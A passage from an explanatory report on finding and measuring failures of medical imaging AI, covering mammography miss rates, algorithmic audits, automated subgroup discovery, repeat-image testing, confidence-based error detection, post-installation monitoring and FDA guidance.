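| Found at screening | 68 of 81 (84%) | 36 of 38 (95%) |
| Found between screenings | 3 of 9 (33%) | 12 of 25 (48%) |
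| All | 71 of 90 (79%) | 48 of 63 (76%) |

The software did better in extremely dense breasts in each of the first two rows, but slightly worse overall. This is Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses a comparison. Cancers found between screenings made up 40% of the cancers in extremely dense breasts but 10% of those in fatty ones. These cancers are harder for the software, partly because some were not yet visible at the last examination.

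The overall difference of three percentage points could easily be due to chance. Studies that include only cancers found by radiologists, like the one in Malmö, leave out many of the hard-to-see cancers in dense breasts and may make the software look better in such breasts than it is. Density can explain an individual miss, such as the partly hidden mass in Seoul, but it doesn't reliably predict which cancers this software will miss.

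### One tumour in two views

None of these studies took a second exposure of the same breast, so they can't show whether the software would miss the same spiculated mass again. Comparing the two standard views is a limited substitute. Of the 126 top-scoring cancers that Koch and colleagues reviewed, Transpara marked 100 in both views. It marked the other 26 in only one view, but one mark was enough, so the miss in the other view didn't matter.

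A tumour can be visible in the view from above but hidden behind other tissue in the view from the side, and a radiologist might also see it in only one. The 26 cases therefore don't show that the software's errors were erratic. Among the cancers Martiniussen and colleagues reviewed that both programs had scored highly, one program marked the right place in both views in 115 of 120 cases and the other in 118. These cancers were probably easier to detect than average, since both programs had given them high scores.

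### Typical and rare anatomy

General multimodal models do much better on typical anatomy than on rare variants. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues gave 22 such models simple questions about 200 medical images. They matched each image of a rare variant, such as fused kidneys or a hand with an extra finger, with an image of the usual anatomy. Average accuracy was 74% on the typical images and 29% on the rare ones. GPT-5, the most accurate model on rare anatomy, fell from 80% to 43%.

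Depending on the model, 65% to 95% of the wrong answers about rare anatomy would have been right for typical anatomy. When the two kidneys had fused, for example, the models answered "two kidneys" in 95% of cases. A model that ignored the image and always gave the usual answer would get every typical image right, so high accuracy on typical images does not prove that a model is using the images. Warning the models about rare variants improved most of the results the researchers compared by 5 to 13 percentage points, but a large gap remained.

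These results concern anatomy rather than disease, so they don't show that software reliably detects typical tumours. A spiculated mass is typical of breast cancer but very unusual in a screening mammogram, since screening found cancer in only 0.7% of the women in Malmö. A model that leans towards the most common answer would lean towards "no cancer" even when the tumour looks exactly like the textbook picture, though Mayer and colleagues did not test this.

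*Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation* (2026) reports that, among women referred for a biopsy, ChatGPT detected 71% of the cancers that appeared as masses but also flagged 87.5% of the masses without cancer (a specificity of 12.5%). Because it flagged masses without cancer more often than those with it, its sensitivity is no evidence that it recognised malignant masses. It detected only 25% of the cancers that appeared as microcalcifications, whereas the specialised programs missed fewer cancers with this sign than with any other.

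## Auditing a network for groups of cases it fails on

Radiologists found the patterns in missed breast cancers only by going back to the images and describing them. A medical algorithmic audit turns this kind of search into a routine procedure. Liu and colleagues adapted it from a general method for auditing AI systems. Its five steps are scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. Either the developer or a hospital can carry it out, although a hospital usually can't change the network.

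The procedure distinguishes a single error from a failure mode, which is a tendency to fail under certain conditions and produces consistent errors. Liu and colleagues also count a correct answer as an error if the network clearly reached it in the wrong way, for example by recognising a collapsed lung from the chest drain. The same shortcut is likely to make the network miss cases later.

### Listing the risks before testing

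In the scoping step, the auditors write down the network's task and intended benefits. The hip network's task was to detect fractures in emergency patients, whom the hospital would then admit under its orthopaedic team. The intended benefits included faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. The auditors also name any outcome so serious that it should never happen.

In mapping, the auditors follow an image from the scanner to the patient's treatment. They note how software prepares the image, which images it rejects, who sees the result and what might catch a mistake. They then do a failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which they list each way a step could fail, the harm that would follow and how urgently the failure needs attention.

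Auditors score each failure for severity, how often it is likely to occur and how hard it is to detect before it does harm. They usually multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. The hip audit used scales from 1 to 4. A severity score of 4 meant possible injury or death. An occurrence score of 4 meant several times a day, and 1 meant no more than once in six months. The audit left out the detection score because staff could not easily have caught most of the failures, so nearly all of them would have scored the same.

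Here is an invented entry for a mammography program that screens 100,000 women a year, in a clinic where no radiologist reads the examinations with low scores:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | The program gives a low score to a clearly visible spiculated mass |
| Possible causes | Dense tissue over part of the mass, few similar masses in training, or no known cause |
| Effect | The diagnosis waits until the next screening or until the woman has symptoms |
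| Existing safeguard | None |
| Severity | 4 |
| Occurrence | 2 (up to about six a year) |
| Detection | 4 (nobody would notice in time) |
| Risk priority number | 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 |
| Response | A radiologist reads some or all of the low-scoring examinations |

The estimate of six a year uses the Swedish and Norwegian figures. If 0.7% of the women have cancer and 29% of the cancers are spiculated masses, there are about 200 such masses, and the program misses up to 3% of them. In a clinic a tenth of the size, the same weakness would cause less than one miss a year, and the occurrence score would drop to 1.

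By comparison, a false alarm that occurs several times a day and that a radiologist quickly dismisses has a severity of 2, an occurrence of 4 and a detection score of 1, so its number is 8. Without the detection score, both failures would have a number of 8, although only the earlier failure can be fatal. Liu and colleagues warn that the number is useful only for ranking risks. They advise against using it to measure safety or to set a threshold for acceptable risk, and note that the results of such analyses can be hard to reproduce.

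The auditors then collect documents about the network and its data. A description of the training set is more useful than the training images, because an overfitted network can do well on those images even if it fails on similar new ones. The description may show that the set contained few patients of a certain kind. Developers rarely let outsiders inspect the network's internal numbers, but auditors can learn nearly as much by submitting new images and recording the answers.

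### Three ways of testing

One way to audit a network is to compare its performance across subgroups chosen in advance. Hospital records usually include each patient's age and sex, so comparing by these takes little work. Other subgroups, such as partly solid lung nodules or X-rays that show a drain, depend on the task, and a radiologist often has to label them.

The choice of measure affects what such a comparison shows. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) presented *meval*, software for comparing subgroups, and tried it on a network that reads chest X-rays. The network's specificity for "no finding" differed significantly between racial groups, but its AUC did not. The groups had similar ROC curves, but using a single threshold put them at different points on those curves. This explained more of the specificity gap than any difference in how well the network ranked the patients.

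In an exploratory error analysis, a radiologist reviews every miss and every false alarm and looks for common features. Correctly read cases are useful for comparison. In the hip audit, this analysis revealed a possible problem with abnormal bone, which nobody had listed as a subgroup beforehand.

Auditors can also test the network on deliberately difficult inputs, which Liu and colleagues call adversarial testing. They describe a study in which DeGrave and colleagues misled a network for detecting COVID-19 by changing the position of the shoulders and the letter that marks the side of the body.

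*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) describes testing classifiers on everyday pictures generated from written descriptions, because a test set may contain almost no examples of a rare group. To limit the number of descriptions, the method covers combinations of only a few properties at a time. Five properties with four possible values each have 1,024 full combinations, but 16 well-chosen ones include every pair of values from different properties. With medical images, a radiologist would still have to confirm that each generated picture matches its description.

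| Test | Errors it can find | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroups named in advance | Consistent errors in groups that somebody thought of | Little for age or sex, but a label on every test image for a property such as a drain |
| Review of every error | Consistent errors that nobody expected, and single errors that look surprising | A look at each error, then labels for any suspected group |
| Deliberately difficult inputs | Consistent errors caused by a particular change, and erratic errors when a trivial change flips the answer | Designing the images and checking that the correct diagnosis is still clear |

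At two minutes an image, a radiologist could review the hip network's ten errors in 20 minutes. Labelling all 400 test images for one property would take about 13 hours. The auditors use the risk priority numbers to help decide which labels are worth that much work.

### Acting on the results

In the reflection step, the auditors decide what to do about the failures they found. The developer can retrain the network with more cases of the kind it got wrong, change the operating point or narrow the intended use. The hospital can add human checks, exclude a group of patients or stop using the network. As with the abnormal hips, excluding a group works only if staff can recognise those patients first, and it may leave them with a worse service.

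Liu and colleagues also suggest agreeing in advance on a minimum performance level below which the hospital switches the network off. They want hospitals to report errors that staff caught in time, because another hospital may not have the same safeguard. Few clinicians have the training for this work. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has recommended that departments using AI appoint a radiologist to carry out regular audits.

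### Automated search for subgroups

When a network makes thousands of errors, software can do some of the sorting. Computer scientists call this slice discovery, a "slice" being a group of images with something in common. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced a method that several later teams have built on. With the ranking step that Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, include in their outline of such methods, the search runs as follows:

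1. A pretrained model turns each image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images.
2. The software groups the images into clusters, using the vectors, the correct labels and the network's answers.
3. It ranks the clusters by error rate.
4. It looks for a phrase that describes each of the worst clusters.

In the second step, Domino estimates how likely each image is to belong to each cluster. Let z be the image's feature vector, y its correct label and ŷ the network's answer. The weight of cluster j is proportional to

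P(j) × P(z | j) × [P(y | j) × P(ŷ | j)]^γ

Here P(j) is the cluster's share of all images, and the other terms measure how well the vector, label and answer fit the cluster. The number γ sets the weight of the label and the answer relative to the image's appearance.

For example, an image of a collapsed lung that the network called healthy could belong to either of two clusters of equal size. In both, 90% of the images show a collapsed lung, but the network called 80% of the images healthy in cluster A and 5% in cluster B. The image looks twice as much like those in B. If γ is 0, only appearance counts, and the image has a 67% probability of belonging to B. If γ is 1, the weights are 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for A and 2 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.09 for B, so the image has an 89% probability of belonging to A. The software alternates between assigning the images and updating the clusters until the result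 settles. Real feature vectors may have more than a hundred entries, so appearance has much more influence than in this example, which is presumably why researchers have used values of γ such as 10.

To describe a cluster, Domino needs a model trained on images together with text, which gives an image and a matching phrase similar vectors. Domino averages the vectors of the images in the cluster and subtracts the average vector of images with the cluster's most common label. If that label is collapsed lung, the subtraction removes what images of collapsed lungs share and leaves what is particular to the cluster. Domino then picks the phrase whose vector best matches the remainder.

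Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino 1,235 times on classifiers with a known weak group, using everyday photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. It found the group in 36% of the tests, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. On photographs, its top-ranked phrase named the group correctly in 35% to 41% of tests, depending on the cause of the weakness. *LADDER* (2024) reports a 50% improvement over Domino and another method on medical images that included mammograms. Even so, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a network has no weak groups, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give a false sense of security.

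In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) applied a version of Domino to a network that detects enlarged hearts. They formed 15 clusters using one set of about 22,000 chest X-rays and measured the network's accuracy on another. The network was around 90% accurate on most clusters but below 60% on some. Grouping the same X-rays by 20 recorded properties, including age, sex and other diseases, revealed no group with accuracy that low.

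The comparison favours the clusters, though, because the software formed them partly from the network's answers, whereas a group defined by age or sex mixes all kinds of answers. The problem is clearest in the team's test on skin lesions, where one cluster had 721 benign lesions, 17 malignant ones and an accuracy of 5%. The network must have called at least 684 of those benign lesions malignant. When malignant lesions are rare, any group made up mostly of images the network called malignant will have a very low accuracy, whatever the images look like. The skin clusters were not just collections of false alarms, since they did correspond to visible features such as colour and size, but the size of the accuracy gap is a poor measure of how much appearance matters.

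### Adding reports and records

Other information that hospitals store with an image can help find the groups of cases a network fails on. In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) added the radiologist's report and the technical data stored with each image, such as the direction of the view. They used chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a public collection from a Boston hospital.

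They deliberately trained networks with one of three weaknesses. One network learned from images in which tubes and other devices went with the absence of a collapsed lung. Another saw very few side views of enlarged hearts. For the third, the researchers flipped 30% of the positive labels on frontal views. Each network trained on 1,000 images, and the search used 300 others, 60 of them from the weak group. The table shows what share of a cluster's ten most typical images belonged to that group, averaged over 100 repetitions:

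| Information used | Devices | Rare side view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and record | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Image, report and record | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Report and record | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Record | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| All errors, without clustering | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

More information did not always help. The record did best on the rare side view, as expected, since the record states the view. For wrong labels, clustering the images was no better than picking errors at random, and with the record alone, more than half of the runs produced no usable cluster. The scores are also optimistic, because the researchers reported the best of up to five clusters for each run, and an auditor who doesn't already know the weak group can't tell which cluster is best.

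To explain a cluster, their software finds words that are more common in the text for the cluster's errors than in the text for correctly read images. For the network with the device problem, it found words such as "tube" and "line". For wrong labels on frontal views, it found "portable", because portable machines usually take frontal views. An auditor could easily have wrongly blamed the portable machine or the sicker patients it is used for.

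### Failures caused by how the image was taken

Some methods, including that of Olesen and colleagues, cluster the feature vectors that the audited network produces. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* argues that this can hide failures caused by image acquisition. A network learns during training to ignore differences between scanners and settings, so its features may leave out the irregularity that caused the error.

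The network computes its score from these features, so anything that changes the score must affect them, but the effect may be misleading. If a coarse noise pattern hides fluid in the lungs, the network may place the image among healthy chests, with nothing to link it to other noisy images. A network that relies on a shortcut, such as a chest drain, does have to represent it in its features. Eyuboglu and colleagues found results consistent with this. On chest X-rays, a classifier's own features gave the worst results when the weak group was rare or mislabelled, but did about as well as other features when a shortcut caused the failure.

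The spectral method uses a Fourier transform to break an image down into ripples of different widths, then records the average strength of the ripples at each width as a profile. It doesn't use the network's features or the content of the image. Fine ripples are weak in a blurred image and strong in a noisy one. The software compares only the shapes of the profiles, not their overall strength, so an image doesn't count as different just because it is brighter.

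The researchers, at the company AZmed, trained networks on 39,000 X-rays from the Stanford collection CheXpert for each of three findings: atelectasis, consolidation and fluid around the lungs. They tested the networks on CheXpert and three other collections. The AUC varied more between spectral clusters than between random groups of the same size and mix of labels, sometimes nearly twice as much. For fluid around the lungs in the ChestX-ray14 collection, the worst cluster had an AUC of 0.645, while the AUCs for groups defined by age, sex and view ranged from 0.824 to 0.863.

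That worst group, with an AUC of 0.645, was a pool of all the clusters with fewer than ten images. Its images had unusual profiles, but not necessarily similar ones, so the result doesn't identify one fault that a hospital could fix. The networks did worse on the pool than on the full test set in seven of nine combinations of finding and outside collection, and better in two. On CheXpert, where the networks had trained, the difference was not marked. These results support checking the physical properties of images, especially at a new hospital. They don't directly test the objection to network features, because the researchers compared their method with random groups, recorded categories and two detectors of unusual images, not with clusters of the network's features.

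### False patterns and fresh cases

If a team tests 20 independent groups that have no real weakness, each at the usual 5% level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent weakness. Sutariya and Petersen's software uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction to reduce this risk. It sorts the groups by p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if there were no real difference. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/20 (0.0025), the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one misses its threshold.

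No such correction is enough when the software built the cluster from the errors themselves. The search gathers errors on purpose, so a high error rate on the same images is not evidence that the network consistently fails on that kind of case.

A convincing description of where a network fails can still be wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of everyday photographs to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where an object detector failed. The researchers then collected more photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object. When the students saw groups found by the search method Domino, 73% of their descriptions were correct, compared with 49% for another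 search method, PlaneSpot, and 35% for randomly chosen errors.

Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs on display were correct only 60% of the time, about the same as for all the clusters. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a close fit can mislead because the software picks out the failures within a group. A cluster might show many missed broccoli florets on pizza even if the detector finds most broccoli on pizza. The three students who saw the same cluster all agreed on a description in only a quarter of cases. Each student took between 30 and 55 minutes to describe 12 groups, so the search reduces the work of an audit but doesn't eliminate it. Radiologists may do better with X-rays than students did with photographs, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with them.

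To avoid clusters that make no clinical sense, *Beyond Metadata* groups cases by named properties, such as image quality or view. Its software estimates these properties from the image itself, after calibration on a small set with known values. The groups are easy to understand, but somebody has to choose the properties in advance.

Olesen and colleagues noticed cables from heart monitors while looking at the best and worst clusters for atelectasis, so they labelled 100 images from each cluster. Among people without atelectasis, 95% of the images in the worst cluster showed cables, compared with 10% in the best. Among people with it, the figures were 50% in the worst cluster and 99% in the best. We would expect this pattern if the network treats cables as a sign of the disease. But the labelled images came from the same clusters that suggested the idea, and the people labelling them weren't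 radiologists.

The same team's network detected collapsed lungs better in one sex than in the other. When the team made chest drains equally common in the test images of men and women, the difference was no longer significant. A similar check for cables would compare false alarm rates between new patients with and without them.

Confirming a weakness may take few cases from the suspected group, but finding them may require searching through many patients. Suppose a network misses 10% of diseased cases, and an audit suggests that it misses 30% in one group. A team could test the network on 25 new diseased cases from that group and count six or more misses as confirmation. Six or more misses would occur 81% of the time if the true rate were 30%, but only 3% of the time if it were 10%. If the group makes up 1.5% of diseased cases, someone would have to search about 1,700 diseased cases to find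 25, without seeing the network's answers.

### Errors that the search passes over

Automated search needs several failures that look alike. A single missed case is harder to find if it is typical, because more correctly read cases surround it. Suppose again that the displaced hip fracture in Adelaide was the only miss among the 74 severe fractures. A good clustering would put all 74 together because they look alike. That cluster's miss rate would be 1.4%, compared with 4.5% for all fractures, so the cluster would look like one of the network's strengths.

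*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this dilution by clustering only the images that the network got wrong. It then ranks the clusters partly by size, because some "reflect noisy failures rather than systematic error modes". Each cluster's score is multiplied by 1 − e^(−N/τ), where N is the number of images in the cluster and τ is a setting. If τ is 10, a cluster of 30 images keeps 95% of its score and a single image keeps 10%. This is a sensible way to save a reviewer's time, but it puts isolated errors at the bottom of the list.

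Flips between near-duplicates are just as hard to see. Two films of the same chest usually have similar feature vectors, so clustering by appearance puts them in the same cluster. If the network gets one right and the other wrong, the cluster's error rate includes both answers but doesn't show that they belong to the same patient. Clustering that gives more weight to the network's answer may put the films in different clusters, which loses the connection between them.

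## Testing for rare and irregular failures

To find the isolated misses and flipped predictions that automated search overlooks, a validation team needs enough typical cases for a rare miss to appear, as well as pairs of images that can reveal a flipped prediction.

### How many cases a rare miss requires

If a network misses a proportion p of typical cases, the chance of seeing at least one miss in n unrelated cases is

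1 − (1 − p)^n

| True miss rate | Chance of at least one miss in 75 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 98% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 53% | 299 |
| 1 in 500 | 14% | 1,497 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 2,995 |

A network that misses 3.9% of typical cases has a 5% chance of getting 75 in a row right, so a test with no misses in 75 cases can't rule out a miss rate that high. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same upper limit on the miss rate, 4%.

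A single observed miss also leaves the miss rate uncertain. If the displaced fracture in Adelaide was the only miss among the 74 severe fractures, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate on such fractures runs from 0.03% to 7.3%.

Few hospitals could assemble 1,500 typical cases. The Adelaide films covered ten years and included about 5,500 fractured hips. Judging by the test pool, roughly 2,000 of these were severely displaced. A test of 1,500 would use three quarters of the displaced fractures, leaving few for training. Collecting 1,500 spiculated masses would take about 740,000 screening examinations at the Swedish and Norwegian rates used earlier. Hospitals have to pool their cases or accept that their tests can rule out only the higher miss rates.

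Extra images of the same patients help less than new patients do. Bungert and colleagues, for example, took five neighbouring slices from each lung nodule. If ρ is the intraclass correlation of the misses, m images from each of k cases are worth only

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent images. With a correlation of 0.8, 1,500 slices from 300 nodules are worth about 357. The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, warns in draft guidance from January 2025 that ignoring such correlation can produce confidence intervals that are too narrow.

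### A test set of typical cases

A good network should get nearly every typical case right, so when a team tests it only on typical cases, they should try to explain each miss. A radiologist selects the cases using a written description, without seeing the network's answers, and keeps only those that readers found in ordinary work. The team has to set the operating point beforehand on an ordinary test set, because otherwise a network that called every image positive would pass.

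The rule is that somebody investigates every miss:

1. Confirm the diagnosis, and check that cropping, rotation or compression did not damage the file the network received.
2. Record how far the score fell below the operating point.
3. Run the network on a second exposure or another view, if there is one.
4. Try mildly edited copies and, if the developer can supply them, retrained networks.
5. Find other cases that share whatever looks unusual about this one, and check the network's answers on them.

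A miss that recurs in step 3 or step 5 is consistent in that respect and one that disappears is erratic, but both count as misses. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, a team needs 299 cases if there are no misses, 473 if there is one and 628 if there are two. Dropping a miss from the count because someone can plausibly explain it would defeat the purpose of the test.

Images that the software rejects need equally strict treatment. The FDA points out that a quality filter may reject difficult cases as "low quality" and so make a network look better than it is. The agency suggests repeating the analysis as if the network had failed on every rejected image. If the software rejects 15 of 1,500 typical cases and reads the rest correctly, its worst-case failure rate is 1% instead of zero.

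The investigation also makes the test set unsuitable for later tests, because the developer can then retrain the network on the cases it missed. A team can avoid this by holding part of the set in reserve.

### A protocol for repeat images

FDA distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility, which is the closeness of repeated measurements taken under different conditions chosen in advance. It accepts that "not every diagnostic device needs a precision study". One reason it gives is radiation, since a second X-ray taken only for a test gives the patient a dose with no benefit.

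The pairs therefore usually have to come from ordinary care, such as two films taken shortly before an operation. The best pairs are taken minutes or hours apart and include patients with and without the disease. The patients should be consecutive so that nobody can choose convenient pairs. A radiologist who hasn't seen the network's answers confirms that nothing relevant changed between exposures. If staff repeated a film because the first was poor, the team should analyse that pair separately, since a flip in the network's answer may reflect the poor image.

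For each exposure, the team records the network's score and answer, the machine and the software version. It then reports how many diseased patients the network found on both images, on only one and on neither, because repeatability alone would not reveal the patients missed on both. The team calculates the flip rate and the limits of agreement from the same records.

The FDA names the standard deviation for each subject and the coefficient of variation as the key statistics, but neither shows whether the variation comes from a few large differences or many small ones. If 99 of 100 pairs have identical scores and the other pair scores 0.01 and 0.98, the within-subject standard deviation is about 0.07. It would be the same if all 100 pairs differed by 0.097, which might not flip any answers. Separately counting extreme flips, in which both scores lie far from the operating point on opposite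 sides, distinguishes the two cases. If one pair in 200 has an extreme flip, a team needs about 600 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing one. With the 169 pairs in the South Korean chest study, the chance would have been 57%.

### Distance from the operating point

Flips near the operating point are expected, so the results should show how far each case was from it. The distance is easier to interpret in terms of z, the number that the network converts into a score. The Stanford threshold for the hip network is 0.0001. A score of 0.01 is as far from that threshold in z as 0.99 is from 0.5, even though the score looks almost borderline.

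The distance should come from the first image alone, not from the average of the two, which can make a confident flip look borderline. An invented report on 600 pairs might read:

| Distance of the first image from the operating point, in z | Pairs | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 | 60 | 21 (35%) |
| 0.5 to 2 | 140 | 14 (10%) |
| Over 2 | 400 | 2 (0.5%) |

The overall flip rate is 6%. A clinic could take a second look at every patient in the first row, but it couldn't identify the two patients in the last row from their first images, so their flips are the ones to investigate individually.

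An answer can flip only if z moves by at least its distance from the operating point. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, proved a version of this for networks that choose among several answers and used it to derive a guarantee. To apply the guarantee to a network with one score, a tester measures how much z changes in each of 199 pairs and takes the 190th smallest change. A new image counts as "stable" if its z is farther than that from the operating point. The chance that a new image is called stable and then flips is at most 5%. If only half of the images qualify as stable, up to 10% of those could flip.

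The method needs no diagnoses, and the bound held in all 84 of Kalita and Singh's runs. They measured changes on edited copies, but the proof also works with second exposures, as long as the new patients resemble the earlier ones. The bound guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, not that it will be correct. On a set of retinal scans, many of their networks' wrong answers stayed the same after every edit. About 40% of the gap between stability and accuracy disappeared once they corrected for a difference in how common each diagnosis was in the training and test images.

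FDA allows repeatability studies with simulated images or phantoms (objects that stand in for a patient). Edited copies of an image can reveal some weaknesses with little effort, but they can't replace pairs of real images. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compared edits with real changes on everyday photographs. A score based on altered copies ranked the photographs by fragility, and the most fragile tenth contained 49% of the failures under mild real changes in one collection and 26% in another. The networks' ordinary confidence did a little worse, at 41% and 21%.

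### Whether confidence reveals errors

A hospital could ask radiologists to check only the answers that the network gives with low confidence. The simplest measure of confidence is the softmax response, the probability the network assigns to its answer. Researchers call an error with high confidence a silent failure, because nothing prompts anyone to check it.

When a network produces a single score, sending its least confident negatives to a radiologist has much the same effect as lowering the operating point. If the operating point is 0.62 and a hospital sends every negative case that scores above 0.30 for review, the radiologist sees exactly the extra cases that an operating point of 0.30 would have flagged, and both approaches miss a tumour that scores 0.01.

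Bungert and colleagues compared nine confidence measures on four tasks. Their error rates, averaged as the least confident answers drop out, depend on accuracy as well as confidence. A network that is wrong on 25% of cases would have an average of 25% if its confidence were useless, and 3.4% if every wrong answer had lower confidence than every right one. The table compares the softmax response with whichever of the nine measures did best in each situation:

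| Task and type of shift | No shift: softmax | No shift: best | With shift: softmax | With shift: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 15.3% | 14.4% | 23.1% | 22.1% |
| Skin lesions, new lesion types | 0.5% | 0.5% | 49.3% | 45.5% |
| Microscope images of cells, new batches | 13.3% | 7.5% | 32.4% | 31.8% |
| Lung nodules on CT, new nodule types | 6.7% | 4.0% | 12.1% | 11.5% |

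The best measure also varied with the situation. The one that reduced the rate for lung nodules from 6.7% to 4.0% did worse than softmax on new types of nodule (12.9%). Another did best on skin images from one clinic but not on images from a second. Averaging over dropout was best overall, but it improved on softmax by at most about one percentage point. Bungert and colleagues concluded that none of the measures could reliably prevent silent failures. Jaeger and colleagues had found that the plain softmax response was best overall on mostly non-medical images.

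In a 2026 study, Chapagai and colleagues examined 303,768 yes-or-no decisions from each of their two chest networks, at the home hospital and at hospitals in California and Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the positive answers were wrong. The researchers measured confidence as the distance in z from the operating point. A correct positive had higher confidence than a wrong one 61% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

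For one network in Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the positive answers lowered the share that were false alarms from 57% to 42%, but also discarded about a third of the true findings. Confidence was better at separating missed findings from correct negatives, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.84. Many of the missed findings scored just below the operating point, so lowering it would also have caught them.

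Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether saliency maps could improve the warning, on the theory that a network that relies on the wrong part of the image is probably wrong. The brightest point of the better network's map fell inside the area radiologists had outlined for 57.5% of 520 findings, compared with 88.8% for points marked by other radiologists. Adding the maps to a confidence-based warning system never raised its AUC by more than about 0.01. In Hanoi, adding them made the warnings for one network slightly worse, because maps concentrated on the chest were associated with wrong answers at the home hospital but with right answers in Hanoi.

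Another way to detect errors is to distrust any answer that changes when software slightly edits the image. In 201 evaluations on everyday and medical images, Kalita and Singh found that this method detected errors less well, on average, than the softmax response in every family of models. For one family, its AUC was 0.057 lower and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Among images at the same distance from a flip in the answer, the size of the change in the output barely predicted whether the answer was right (an AUC of 0.515).

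The edits did help where something had distorted the confidence score. They separated adversarial images from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax. They also helped with some kinds of image noise, but not with other kinds of change.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) reports that softmax confidence detected errors with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.85 on photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage, but only 0.55 on ImageNet-A, a collection of unedited photographs chosen because a network had misclassified them. That selection makes 0.55 a rough worst case, lower than ordinary use would give. Still, confidence can't be expected to flag the same kind of error in medical images, such as a typical tumour that a network classifies as healthy with high confidence.

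### Monitoring after installation

A network that passed its tests can get worse after installation, even though its weights stay fixed. Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology*, list equipment upgrades, changes in staff or patients, and new diseases among the causes. They add that manufacturers do not always do the recommended monitoring.

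The share of positive answers is the easiest quantity to monitor because it requires no confirmed diagnoses. Suppose an emergency department X-rays 400 hips a month, 14% of them fractured, and the Adelaide network classifies about 56 as positive. If its sensitivity fell to the 75% seen at Stanford, the monthly count would drop to about 42. Chance alone typically moves the count by about 7, so one low month would be weak evidence of a decline, but four in a row would be hard to attribute to chance.

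The same chart would never reveal that the network had missed an obvious fracture. About 20 of the 56 fractures would be severely displaced, and if the network missed one in 74 of these, the count would fall by one about every four months. To find such a miss, somebody has to compare the network's negative answers with later scans, operations and return visits. A change in the images or the saliency maps doesn't prove that the network is failing. Chapagai and colleagues found that their maps shifted between hospitals in ways that did not show whether the answers had become less reliable.

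Two inexpensive checks are better suited to irregular failures. A hospital can keep a fixed set of image files and run them again after any change to the network, the image archive or the resizing software. Any difference in the results beyond rounding means something in the processing chain has changed. The hospital can also save the network's scores whenever staff repeat an X-ray for reasons unrelated to the test, which adds pairs for the repeat-image test without exposing anyone to extra radiation.

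### What the FDA and other regulators ask for

The draft guidance quoted above covers AI devices from development to use in hospitals. FDA recommends that manufacturers evaluate repeatability and reproducibility "when feasible, and appropriate". A device that estimates a quantity for which an accepted measurement exists may need a study that evaluates both. The draft notes that image classifiers are sensitive to shifts, rotation, lighting and noise, and that this problem could be common in software that uses a phone's camera. The recommendations are not final, and Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing the guidance is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

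Binding rules depend on the type of device. US regulations on eCFR require makers of software that measures iron in the liver to demonstrate its repeatability and reproducibility. Makers of software that moves urgent scans up the queue must report diagnostic accuracy with its statistical uncertainty and break the results down by factors such as lesion type, disease stage and imaging equipment, according to FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*. This breakdown can reveal consistent errors within those groups, but not cases where the software gives different answers for two films of the same patient.

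In the draft, FDA also recommends analyzing results by subgroup, including by sex, age, race, hospital and equipment. The subgroups don't have to be large enough for firm conclusions unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about one of them. As the first table in this section shows, finding no misses in a small subgroup is only weak evidence that misses are rare in it.

FDA suggests that manufacturers monitor changes in patients, images, data quality and the way staff use the device, and plan how to respond. It generally doesn't require a monitoring plan on the 510(k) route, where a manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It may require a plan for a new type of device or as a condition of premarket approval, the strictest route. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a hospital can't tell them about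 a miss it never discovers. According to Stogiannos and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act and Medical Device Regulation both require surveillance after a product goes on sale.

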